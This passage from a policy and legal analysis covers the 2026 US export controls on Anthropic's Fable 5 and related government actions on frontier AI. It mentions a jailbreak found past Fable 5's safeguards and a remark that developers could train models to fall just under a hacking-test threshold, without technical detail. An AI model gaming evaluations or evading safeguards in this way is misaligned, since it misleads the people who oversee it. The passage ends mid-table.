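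The other ground is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" of any item subject to the regulations if there is an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will use it. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, as well as countries under stricter embargoes, such as Iran and North Korea. It defines the forbidden use narrowly, as helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain certain military equipment in support of an intelligence organisation such as Russia's GRU.

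Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using section 744.22 to restrict every foreign person. BIS reviews licence applications under that section with a presumption of denial. Applied literally, that presumption would cover a French hospital that wanted to use Fable 5 to check its software.

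### Whether using a hosted model is an export

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things Commerce might be trying to control. The legal difficulty depends on which one Commerce chooses.

| What Commerce might control | Whose access would need a licence | Main difficulty for Commerce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary customers never receive the weights |
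| Particular answers, such as working attack code | Foreign users who obtain those answers | Commerce has to connect the answers to an item it already controls |
| Any use of the hosted model | Every foreign user | BIS has treated remote use of software as a service |

The Commerce Department has the clearest legal authority over weights. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the export control list. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so a model with a trillion weights would reach that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

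The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats it as rescinded. But Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it, as does the export control specialist Chris McGuire in an interview with ChinaTalk. If the rule has not been formally rescinded, officials might be able to start enforcing it again without writing a new one.

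A licence requirement covering only model weights wouldn't affect ordinary customers, but it could stop foreign researchers at an AI company from doing their jobs. Rozenshtein points out that these researchers may include the people needed to fix the fault that worried the government.

Commerce can also reasonably claim authority over some of a model's answers. The regulations define technology partly as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and it makes no difference whether a person or a machine wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute on models from four leading American developers. With ordinary questions and no jailbreaks, every model produced information that would probably count as controlled under the separate rules for weapons exports. The testers didn't build anything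 to check the answers, so the tests don't show that the information would work.

On this theory, an AI company is the exporter when a foreign user obtains a controlled answer, and a jailbreak wouldn't automatically excuse the company. But Commerce's letter to Anthropic restricted the models as a whole and didn't mention particular answers. According to Mayer Brown, the letter also didn't identify any controlled item that the models help people make or use.

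The claim that all use of a hosted model is an export conflicts with BIS's earlier positions. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology doesn't count as a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. A Fable 5 user sees the model's answers but not its weights or code.

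Commerce could reply that a determined user can obtain a model's abilities through distillation (training another model on its answers). Harvard Law Review compares this with recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that computers run. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of slow, imperfect extraction should make a chatbot's answers a deemed export when it doesn't make object code one. The distillation argument would also turn almost every foreigner's conversation with an American chatbot into a potential export.

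The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend export law to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The House passed it in January 2026, according to Rozenshtein, and Mayer Brown still listed it as pending in June. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't already have this authority. That inference is reasonable but weak, because legislators sometimes propose a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

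Anthropic might also have relied on the exception for published software, which Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But that argument is hard to reconcile with its better one, that it hasn't exported the model to customers because they never receive it. If they never receive it, Anthropic hasn't published it either.

### The government's best case

The government's best case is that a foreign intelligence officer who can use a hosted model to find and exploit flaws in a power company's software has much of what a stolen copy would provide. Export law has covered intangible technology for decades. Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the resulting argument that officials should stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later, because if they wait and turn out to be right about the danger, they can't undo any attacks that happened in the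 meantime.

This is also an argument for the order's breadth. Section 744.22(b) covers the risk of diversion, so Commerce doesn't have to prove that any particular customer works for the GRU. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice. A ban limited to Russia and China might have achieved little, since an intelligence officer could open an account posing as a Canadian student.

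But this argument justifies only a narrower order than the one Commerce issued, with identity checks and perhaps a halt to new accounts. It doesn't show why a foreign researcher whom Anthropic had already vetted, or a well-known bank in an allied country, posed an unacceptable risk. Commerce probably does have authority over weights and some dangerous answers. Its claim to authority over all foreign use of a hosted model looks weak, though BIS can change its past interpretations, and a court might defer to it on national security.

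Other laws would have had their own problems. Section 744.6 of the regulations restricts services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence, so BIS wouldn't have to show that anything was exported. That would make it a better fit for a hosted model, but it wouldn't easily justify excluding a French hospital. Treasury sanctions already cover some cloud services for Russia, but the main sanctions statute bars restrictions on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

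Export law doesn't let the Commerce Department stop a company from serving Americans. Fable 5 went offline for Americans too because Anthropic couldn't separate them from other users. A developer that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving Americans, though such checks would be expensive and intrusive.

### Legion's lawsuit and the limits on court review

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its product on Fable 5, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model counted as informational material.

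Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, so the court never ruled on these arguments. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency can cut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". "Without evidence" is an overstatement, because officials had a report of a jailbreak, though they hadn't published it for anyone to check. The controls lasted 18 days, which is rarely long enough for a court to decide a case like this. Future restrictions could also end before a court rules on whether they were legal.

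A company that gets a hearing would still have fewer arguments than usual. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), section 4821 of the same law, exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. That Act normally requires agencies to invite public comment on new rules and lets courts overturn arbitrary or poorly reasoned decisions. A court therefore can't use it to cancel an export letter merely because the evidence was weak.

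A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or lies wholly outside the agency's legal authority, but arguments about authority seldom succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court stressed that an ordinary legal mistake is not enough, and that the agency must have acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition in a statute. Commerce might win by pointing to the words in section 4817 about informing a person, even if a court disagreed with its reading of "export".

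### Reading the executive order closely

Executive Order 14409 leaves the Commerce Department with every export power it already had, including over companies that cooperate. Section 3(c), as printed in the Federal Register, begins "Nothing in this section", so it only stops officials from using the voluntary framework as their authority for requiring a licence. Section 5(a) covers the whole order and preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", which includes Commerce's authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

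A company could therefore complete the 30-day review, let officials help choose its first partners, and still receive an is-informed letter the day after launch. The order contains no safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from penalties if it takes certain steps.

The June controls did not legally contradict section 3(c), because the licence requirement came from export law and not from the framework. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls them a "stark contradiction" of that section, which is fair as a comment on policy. A developer who read the order on 2 June would hardly have expected a licence requirement ten days later.

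The order also doesn't stop test results from reaching BIS. CAISI and BIS are both part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Anthropic. But the order lists "use" among the subjects the framework's protections should cover, so a company could ask officials to promise not to base export controls on its test results.

Officials would have good reason to refuse full immunity, since the government shouldn't have to ignore a test that shows a model is dangerous, and a developer could protect a dangerous model simply by submitting it. A company is more likely to get a promise that officials will describe any problem in writing and allow a short time to fix it before they restrict the model, except in an emergency.

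### The Pentagon's powers

The government can also pressure AI companies as their customer. In January 2026 War Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The government normally uses this label for a supplier whose products an enemy might use to spy on or sabotage government systems.

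Anthropic's earlier close cooperation with the Pentagon did not prevent the designation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes 18 months of vetting, after which the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

The Pentagon relied on two procurement statutes, and the courts have reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 was unlawful. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found the decision arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act. A company couldn't normally challenge an export letter on that ground.

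The other designation, under 41 U.S.C. 4713, still stands. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge on 25 September. The majority held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of Hegseth's job. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the decision leaves American firms open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

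The California ruling gives some protection to a company that argues with the government in public. But Anthropic had unusually good evidence, because senior officials had publicly insulted it while restricting it. Officials who kept quiet about their motives would be harder to sue. Judge Lin also accepted that the Pentagon can choose its own suppliers, so it can lawfully drop a company that refuses to allow "any lawful use".

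Three days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act instead, and suggested that he could use it to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It is unclear whether it also lets the government require a company to change its product.

The government can also use the Act to obtain information. In 2023 President Biden used it in an executive order to make developers report safety test results and how they protected their weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but a later president could try the same approach with a company that refused to share anything voluntarily.

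### Proposals to limit or regularise these powers

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish the technical features that make a model a concern and put models with those features in 0Y521, a temporary category of its control list. BIS already used this category for AI in January 2020, when it added certain software for training neural networks to analyse satellite images. Published criteria would let a company judge the risk of export controls before sharing a model, and would apply to its competitors too.

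A threshold for computing power is easier to publish than one for hacking ability. Developers could train a model to score just below the threshold on a public hacking test, and Executive Order 14409 keeps the government's own tests classified. But a computing threshold goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take only about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later, which is below a threshold of 10²⁶.

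Others want milder measures. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the United States lacks both a trusted process for evaluating frontier models and proportionate remedies for any problems found. Such remedies might include blocking one type of request or pausing new accounts. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model will have vulnerabilities that need fixing. If any jailbreak were enough to justify a shutdown, every model could be shut down, so officials need some test of how serious a fault is.

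The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. It wants Congress to set the conditions, including mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional power to overrule the decision. Disclosure would make it harder for officials to favour one company secretly, but publishing the details of an unfixed jailbreak would help attackers. Officials could immediately give the company and a judge the full details and the public a summary, then publish the rest once the company had fixed the fault.

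In August the Center described two newly introduced bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to deal with some of these issues. Neither appears to have become law, and both would lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless enacted before then.

Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds unacceptable risks. He also wanted protection against political favouritism. In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker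 than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision overriding some state laws.

Requiring a judge's approval would reverse the order of events in June, when Commerce acted first and left others to sue. Approval needn't take long, because courts can hear emergency requests within hours and examine classified evidence in private. The standard of proof is harder to defend, because a model that helps criminals break into one hospital after another could do great harm without posing a risk that a judge would call catastrophic or imminent. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this standard, which the government would have struggled to meet in Anthropic's own case.

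The Center for American Progress wants its proposed safeguards to apply whichever legal power the government uses. This is essential because if Congress required a court order under a new AI law but left export law unchanged, officials who couldn't persuade a judge could send an is-informed letter instead.

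## What happened to companies that cooperated in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a frontier model that it had already shown to the government, and officials restricted both. Anthropic had to withdraw its model, which the public was already using. OpenAI limited its launch to a few customers for about two weeks. Later in the year, both companies told officials about weaknesses in widely used encryption, and the NSA reportedly asked them to pause their research into those weaknesses.

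### Anthropic's dealings with officials before the launch

In April Anthropic had given an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to a small group of companies, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. (HSF Kramer calls the April model Mythos 5, which actually came out in June.) Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that the programme began with 12 American partners, and that Anthropic consulted security agencies when it added about 40 more.

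From late April, Anthropic worked with two White House offices, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies while they developed the approach in Executive Order 14409. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries later led the government's response to Fable 5, so the company had already worked with the departments that restricted it.

Officials also helped test Fable 5, the version meant for the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it made clear at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible, as they are for every model.

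It is unclear whether officials agreed to the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says that the company notified the government several times of the planned 9 June release date and that officials didn't object. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's stronger claim that the government had explicitly approved the release. Neither side appears to have published a document that would settle the question, so a company in this position should ask for a written answer.

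Administration officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. This complaint has little basis in the order, because the review it describes is voluntary and officials hadn't yet designed it. A 30-day review starting the day President Trump signed the order would have lasted into July.

### The dispute over who could use Mythos

Anthropic and the government were already in dispute over which organisations could use Mythos. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* relays a Washington Post report that Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, which the administration approved. The company later told officials it had given access to about 50 more, and took several days to name them. The administration then began reviewing whether to use export controls.

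One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it to China. Anthropic ended the carrier's access days before the June controls. The White House told Axios that it had threatened Anthropic with export controls over the matter, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat.

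The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo recommends some caution, because Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the Post, and a warning from Amazon reportedly triggered the controls. That's a fair point about the Post's motives, but the White House told Axios about an earlier threat, so the Post isn't the only source for the claim that officials were considering controls before the launch.

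### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Within days, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on Thursday during a call about something else. The sources said that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and that he did so that day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

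The warning may have been less accidental than these sources suggest. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. Axios reports that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

The table shows the sequence on Friday 12 June, with the origin of each claim.

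| Eastern time | Event | Who says so |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the day | Officials spend hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model | An administration official, to Axios |
| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat | A source at Anthropic, to Axios |
| 5:21 pm | Commerce's letter arrives | Anthropic |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |

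The letter barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both down worldwide. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether Anthropic refused to act

Officials say they asked Anthropic to act voluntarily and imposed controls only after it refused. Axios reported the request on 13 June, citing an unnamed official. Senior White House officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation. Politico also reported that Bessent had told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, a White House adviser, made the claim under his own name, writing on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. Later articles, such as *Anthropic's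 AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), credit Politico, so they don't independently confirm the account.

All of these accounts come from the administration's side, and Sacks had been publicly attacking Anthropic since at least October 2025. A source at Anthropic agrees that officials demanded the models' removal, but describes an ultimatum without an explanation. Anthropic's leaders spent the calls arguing that the jailbreak was narrow and relatively simple, and that people could get the same results from other models. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem.

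Most likely, Anthropic was willing to discuss a fix but declined to take a popular product offline for a fault it considered minor. Whether that was reasonable depends on how serious the jailbreak was, which the two sides judged very differently.

Anthropic may not have known which concerns it needed to address. The company says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had described the evidence for the jailbreak only verbally. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic told him that officials hadn't raised this when they discussed the jailbreak and the controls with the company. If that suspicion did influence the decision, Anthropic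 could not have fully addressed the government's concerns by discussing the jailbreak alone.

### The effects abroad

The letter made no exception for allies, even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers there had been using the model when it went offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the withdrawal also weakened allies' cyber capabilities.

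Politicians in Europe took the shutdown as an argument for sovereign AI, the idea that a country should control the models and computers it depends on. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, called the episode a "wake-up call". Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, drew a similar lesson about sovereignty but blamed British regulators for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI. These statements show political alarm but aren't evidence that any government or company stopped buying American models.

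Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) describes how the controls also undercut a policy of the same administration. In July 2025 President Trump created a programme to sell allies complete AI systems, including American models, with faster export licence reviews. A foreign ministry that buys such a system now has to consider that Washington could cut off the model in an evening. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank says the move is "not great news" for American technology firms if it proves more than a temporary blip. The controls on Anthropic were temporary, but the government still has the power to impose them. HSF Kramer advises businesses that use American models to review their supplier contracts and plan for a sudden loss of access.

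### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic had reached Washington by Sunday 14 June. By Tuesday the talks had ended without agreement. On Wednesday Amodei and Trump attended the same discussion at the G7 summit in France, where Amodei reportedly urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. By Thursday, according to Politico, the two sides were working on a deal.

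Commerce first eased its restrictions on 26 June, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, thus returned first, to users the government had approved. This suggests officials cared at least as much about who used the model as about what it could do.

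Commerce lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer, because Anthropic was still talking with the government about access for Glasswing's international partners when the controls ended. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

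Anthropic had also worked with the government to train a new filter. It blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company's handling of foreign access is less clear. In *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, Axios couldn't establish what had changed, and the model returned to users in other countries without any announced nationality check. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic's updated privacy policy says it may collect citizenship and nationality information, which could spare its American users from restrictions in another such dispute.

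### Anthropic's four commitments

When the controls ended, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

1. **Early access.** Designated agencies will get expanded access before broad release to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's evaluators.
2. **Information about safeguards.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify officials and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publishing them, and take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse that the executive order created.
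3. **Joint research.** Dedicated teams will work on the government's priorities in AI security, with a significant allocation of computing power for government testing and research.
4. **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with officials and competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers, and contribute tests and tools.

Much of this extends existing work, since Anthropic had already been testing with government partners for nearly two years. The wording also gives the company some flexibility, because it doesn't specify who decides whether a model "materially" advances the frontier. But the second commitment could make a leak more damaging, because officials will regularly receive details of jailbreaks and new safeguards.

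The government doesn't appear to have promised anything comparable in return, such as notice before it restricts another model. Anthropic was in a poor position to insist because its best model was offline and it had filed for a stock market listing. Bove points out that open hostility from the administration could have obstructed the listing.

### What the Fable 5 case proves

The case doesn't show that sharing a model with the government caused the export controls. Amazon reportedly triggered them with a jailbreak it found in a product that was already on sale. Amazon could have found the same jailbreak, and Jassy could have made the same call, even if Anthropic had never shown officials anything.

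The list of Mythos partners complicates this conclusion. If the Post's account is right, the review of export controls began after Anthropic told officials about the 50 additional organisations. That disclosure may have made the later controls more likely. But it concerned customers rather than weights or technical secrets, and officials seem to have objected mainly because Anthropic gave the organisations access before naming them. The dispute is therefore as much a reason to tell officials sooner as to tell them less.

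Cooperation didn't prevent the controls in this case, so it doesn't guarantee that a company will avoid restrictions. But a single case isn't enough to tell whether cooperation makes restrictions less likely.

The earlier record is slightly reassuring, since none of the evaluations CAISI had completed by May is known to have led to a restriction on a launch. The change in June probably had more to do with hacking ability than with cooperation. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market didn't reach Mythos's level, and that any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. If officials apply that rule consistently, a company that keeps its strongest model secret until launch could face the same treatment and have less goodwill with officials.

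HSF Kramer concludes that engaging with the government may get a company out of export controls faster than suing. This is plausible because Anthropic had its models back before any court ruled on the order. But nobody knows how quickly a court would have acted if Anthropic itself had asked for an emergency ruling.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a research organisation, warned that the case could make other developers less open with the government. OpenAI instead became more open with it.

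### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release of GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic's models went offline (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices then asked the company to release the model only to government-approved partners. Axios describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The source said the offices made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

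OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about the request on 24 June. According to The Information, he said a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. Altman also spoke that day with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview began on 26 June with about 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the launch at the government's request. It doesn't think this should become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone two days later.

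A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejects that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases rested entirely with the companies. This accurately describes the executive order, but it doesn't fit well with what other officials said. A week earlier, Lutnick had written on X that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5".

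| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When officials stepped in | Three days after release | Before release |
| What they used | A binding letter with criminal penalties | A request |
| Who had access in the meantime | Nobody | About 20 organisations |
| Time until general access | 19 days from the letter | 13 days from the preview |

OpenAI fared better than Anthropic because no existing customer lost a product and the company could use the preview to improve its safeguards. A delayed launch usually costs a developer less than a recall, so developers have good reason to press officials for their objections before the release date.

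It is harder to know how freely OpenAI agreed. Fortune (2026) notes that the company describes its situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But Altman agreed to the limits less than two weeks after Commerce had forced a competitor's product off the market, and he had good reason to think the same could happen to OpenAI. OpenAI also had a better relationship with the administration. The two companies' different outcomes could therefore reflect timing and politics as much as how well each cooperated.

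### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online banking and private messages secure (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The agency also reportedly wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinates closely with it.

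VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traces the request to private conversations that began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They hadn't broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused.

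On 5 December the two companies responded with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods.

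The statement neither confirms a request to pause nor announces a pause. It argues that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries, which reads like a reply to the NSA. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House promoted the statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton wrote that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord", so he was already citing a voluntary accord as a standard that the companies had to meet.

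The NSA has since disputed the reports, as Barrett (2026) wrote on 8 December in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. Both accounts could be true if the agency asked for a pause in one narrow area of research and doesn't regard that as slowing AI.

If the reports are right, this is better evidence than the Fable 5 case that disclosure can lead to restrictions, because officials apparently learned of the findings from the companies. But the disclosure also did a lot of good. On 2 December the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing what AI companies had told it privately, and eight technology companies backed the call. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. If the AI companies had kept quiet, banks and hospitals would have had less time to replace weak encryption before somebody else found the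 same flaws.

The NSA's reported request also had a sensible purpose, because a partial method for breaking encryption would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. But a pause would bind only the companies that agreed to it. No penalty for declining is publicly known.

### Models released since July

OpenAI announced in September that it would soon release its Astra model broadly, but only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber capabilities at first. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company said the model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. It is unclear whether officials had any part in the release plan.

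No developer appears to have announced that a later model passed the government's review without restrictions. This is only weak evidence that none did, because the framework and its results are secret and a company whose model passes without objection has little reason to publicise the review. Staged releases seem to have continued, judging by the messages about trusted partners that the White House withheld from Protect Democracy in October.

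Some restrictions may be secret too. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" and that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows. He names neither the models nor his source, so the claim deserves some caution. If it is true, the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are only the ones that became public, and developers can't use them to estimate how often officials object to a model or how long a typical delay lasts.

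## Whether officials can judge what they receive

Officials need to understand what a model can do to make a good decision about restricting or approving it. CAISI, the office with the most experience testing frontier models, is small and has had an unsettled year. The agencies that now lead pre-release review know a lot about hacking and national security, but less about AI models.

### Money, staff and pay

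CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives CAISI about $15 million and the British institute almost six times as much. The higher CAISI figure includes half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Both sources imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

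CAISI doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but its $15 million budget gives a rough limit. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, the budget would pay for at most about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer puts its total staff at over three times CAISI's.

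The $350,000 estimate is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. NIST can pay senior researchers more under special rules, but still far less than companies can. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, ten times CAISI's annual appropriation. Meta disputed how common such offers were.

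Companies can also move people quickly. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards by transferring staff from other teams. It hasn't published the totals, so an exact comparison with CAISI isn't possible.

CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job, partly because the administration disliked Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST has been acting director since.

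Transformer describes CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. A few skilled people can find a serious flaw in a model, but they can't thoroughly examine every leading model in the same month.

### Who tests and who decides

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention CAISI, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* points out. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI was instructed to take down its May announcement of new testing agreements shortly after posting it, while the White House was working out the order. The Commerce Department declined to discuss CAISI's lack of a role in the order. The agreements seem to have survived, since CAISI kept testing models.

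In June the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In a letter released by his office (2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let publication resume. He noted that CAISI's published work had exposed significant security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such reports also let outside researchers check CAISI's methods. Without them, outsiders know about its work mainly from what companies choose to repeat.

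The table shows how the work is now divided.

| Body | Role in judging models |
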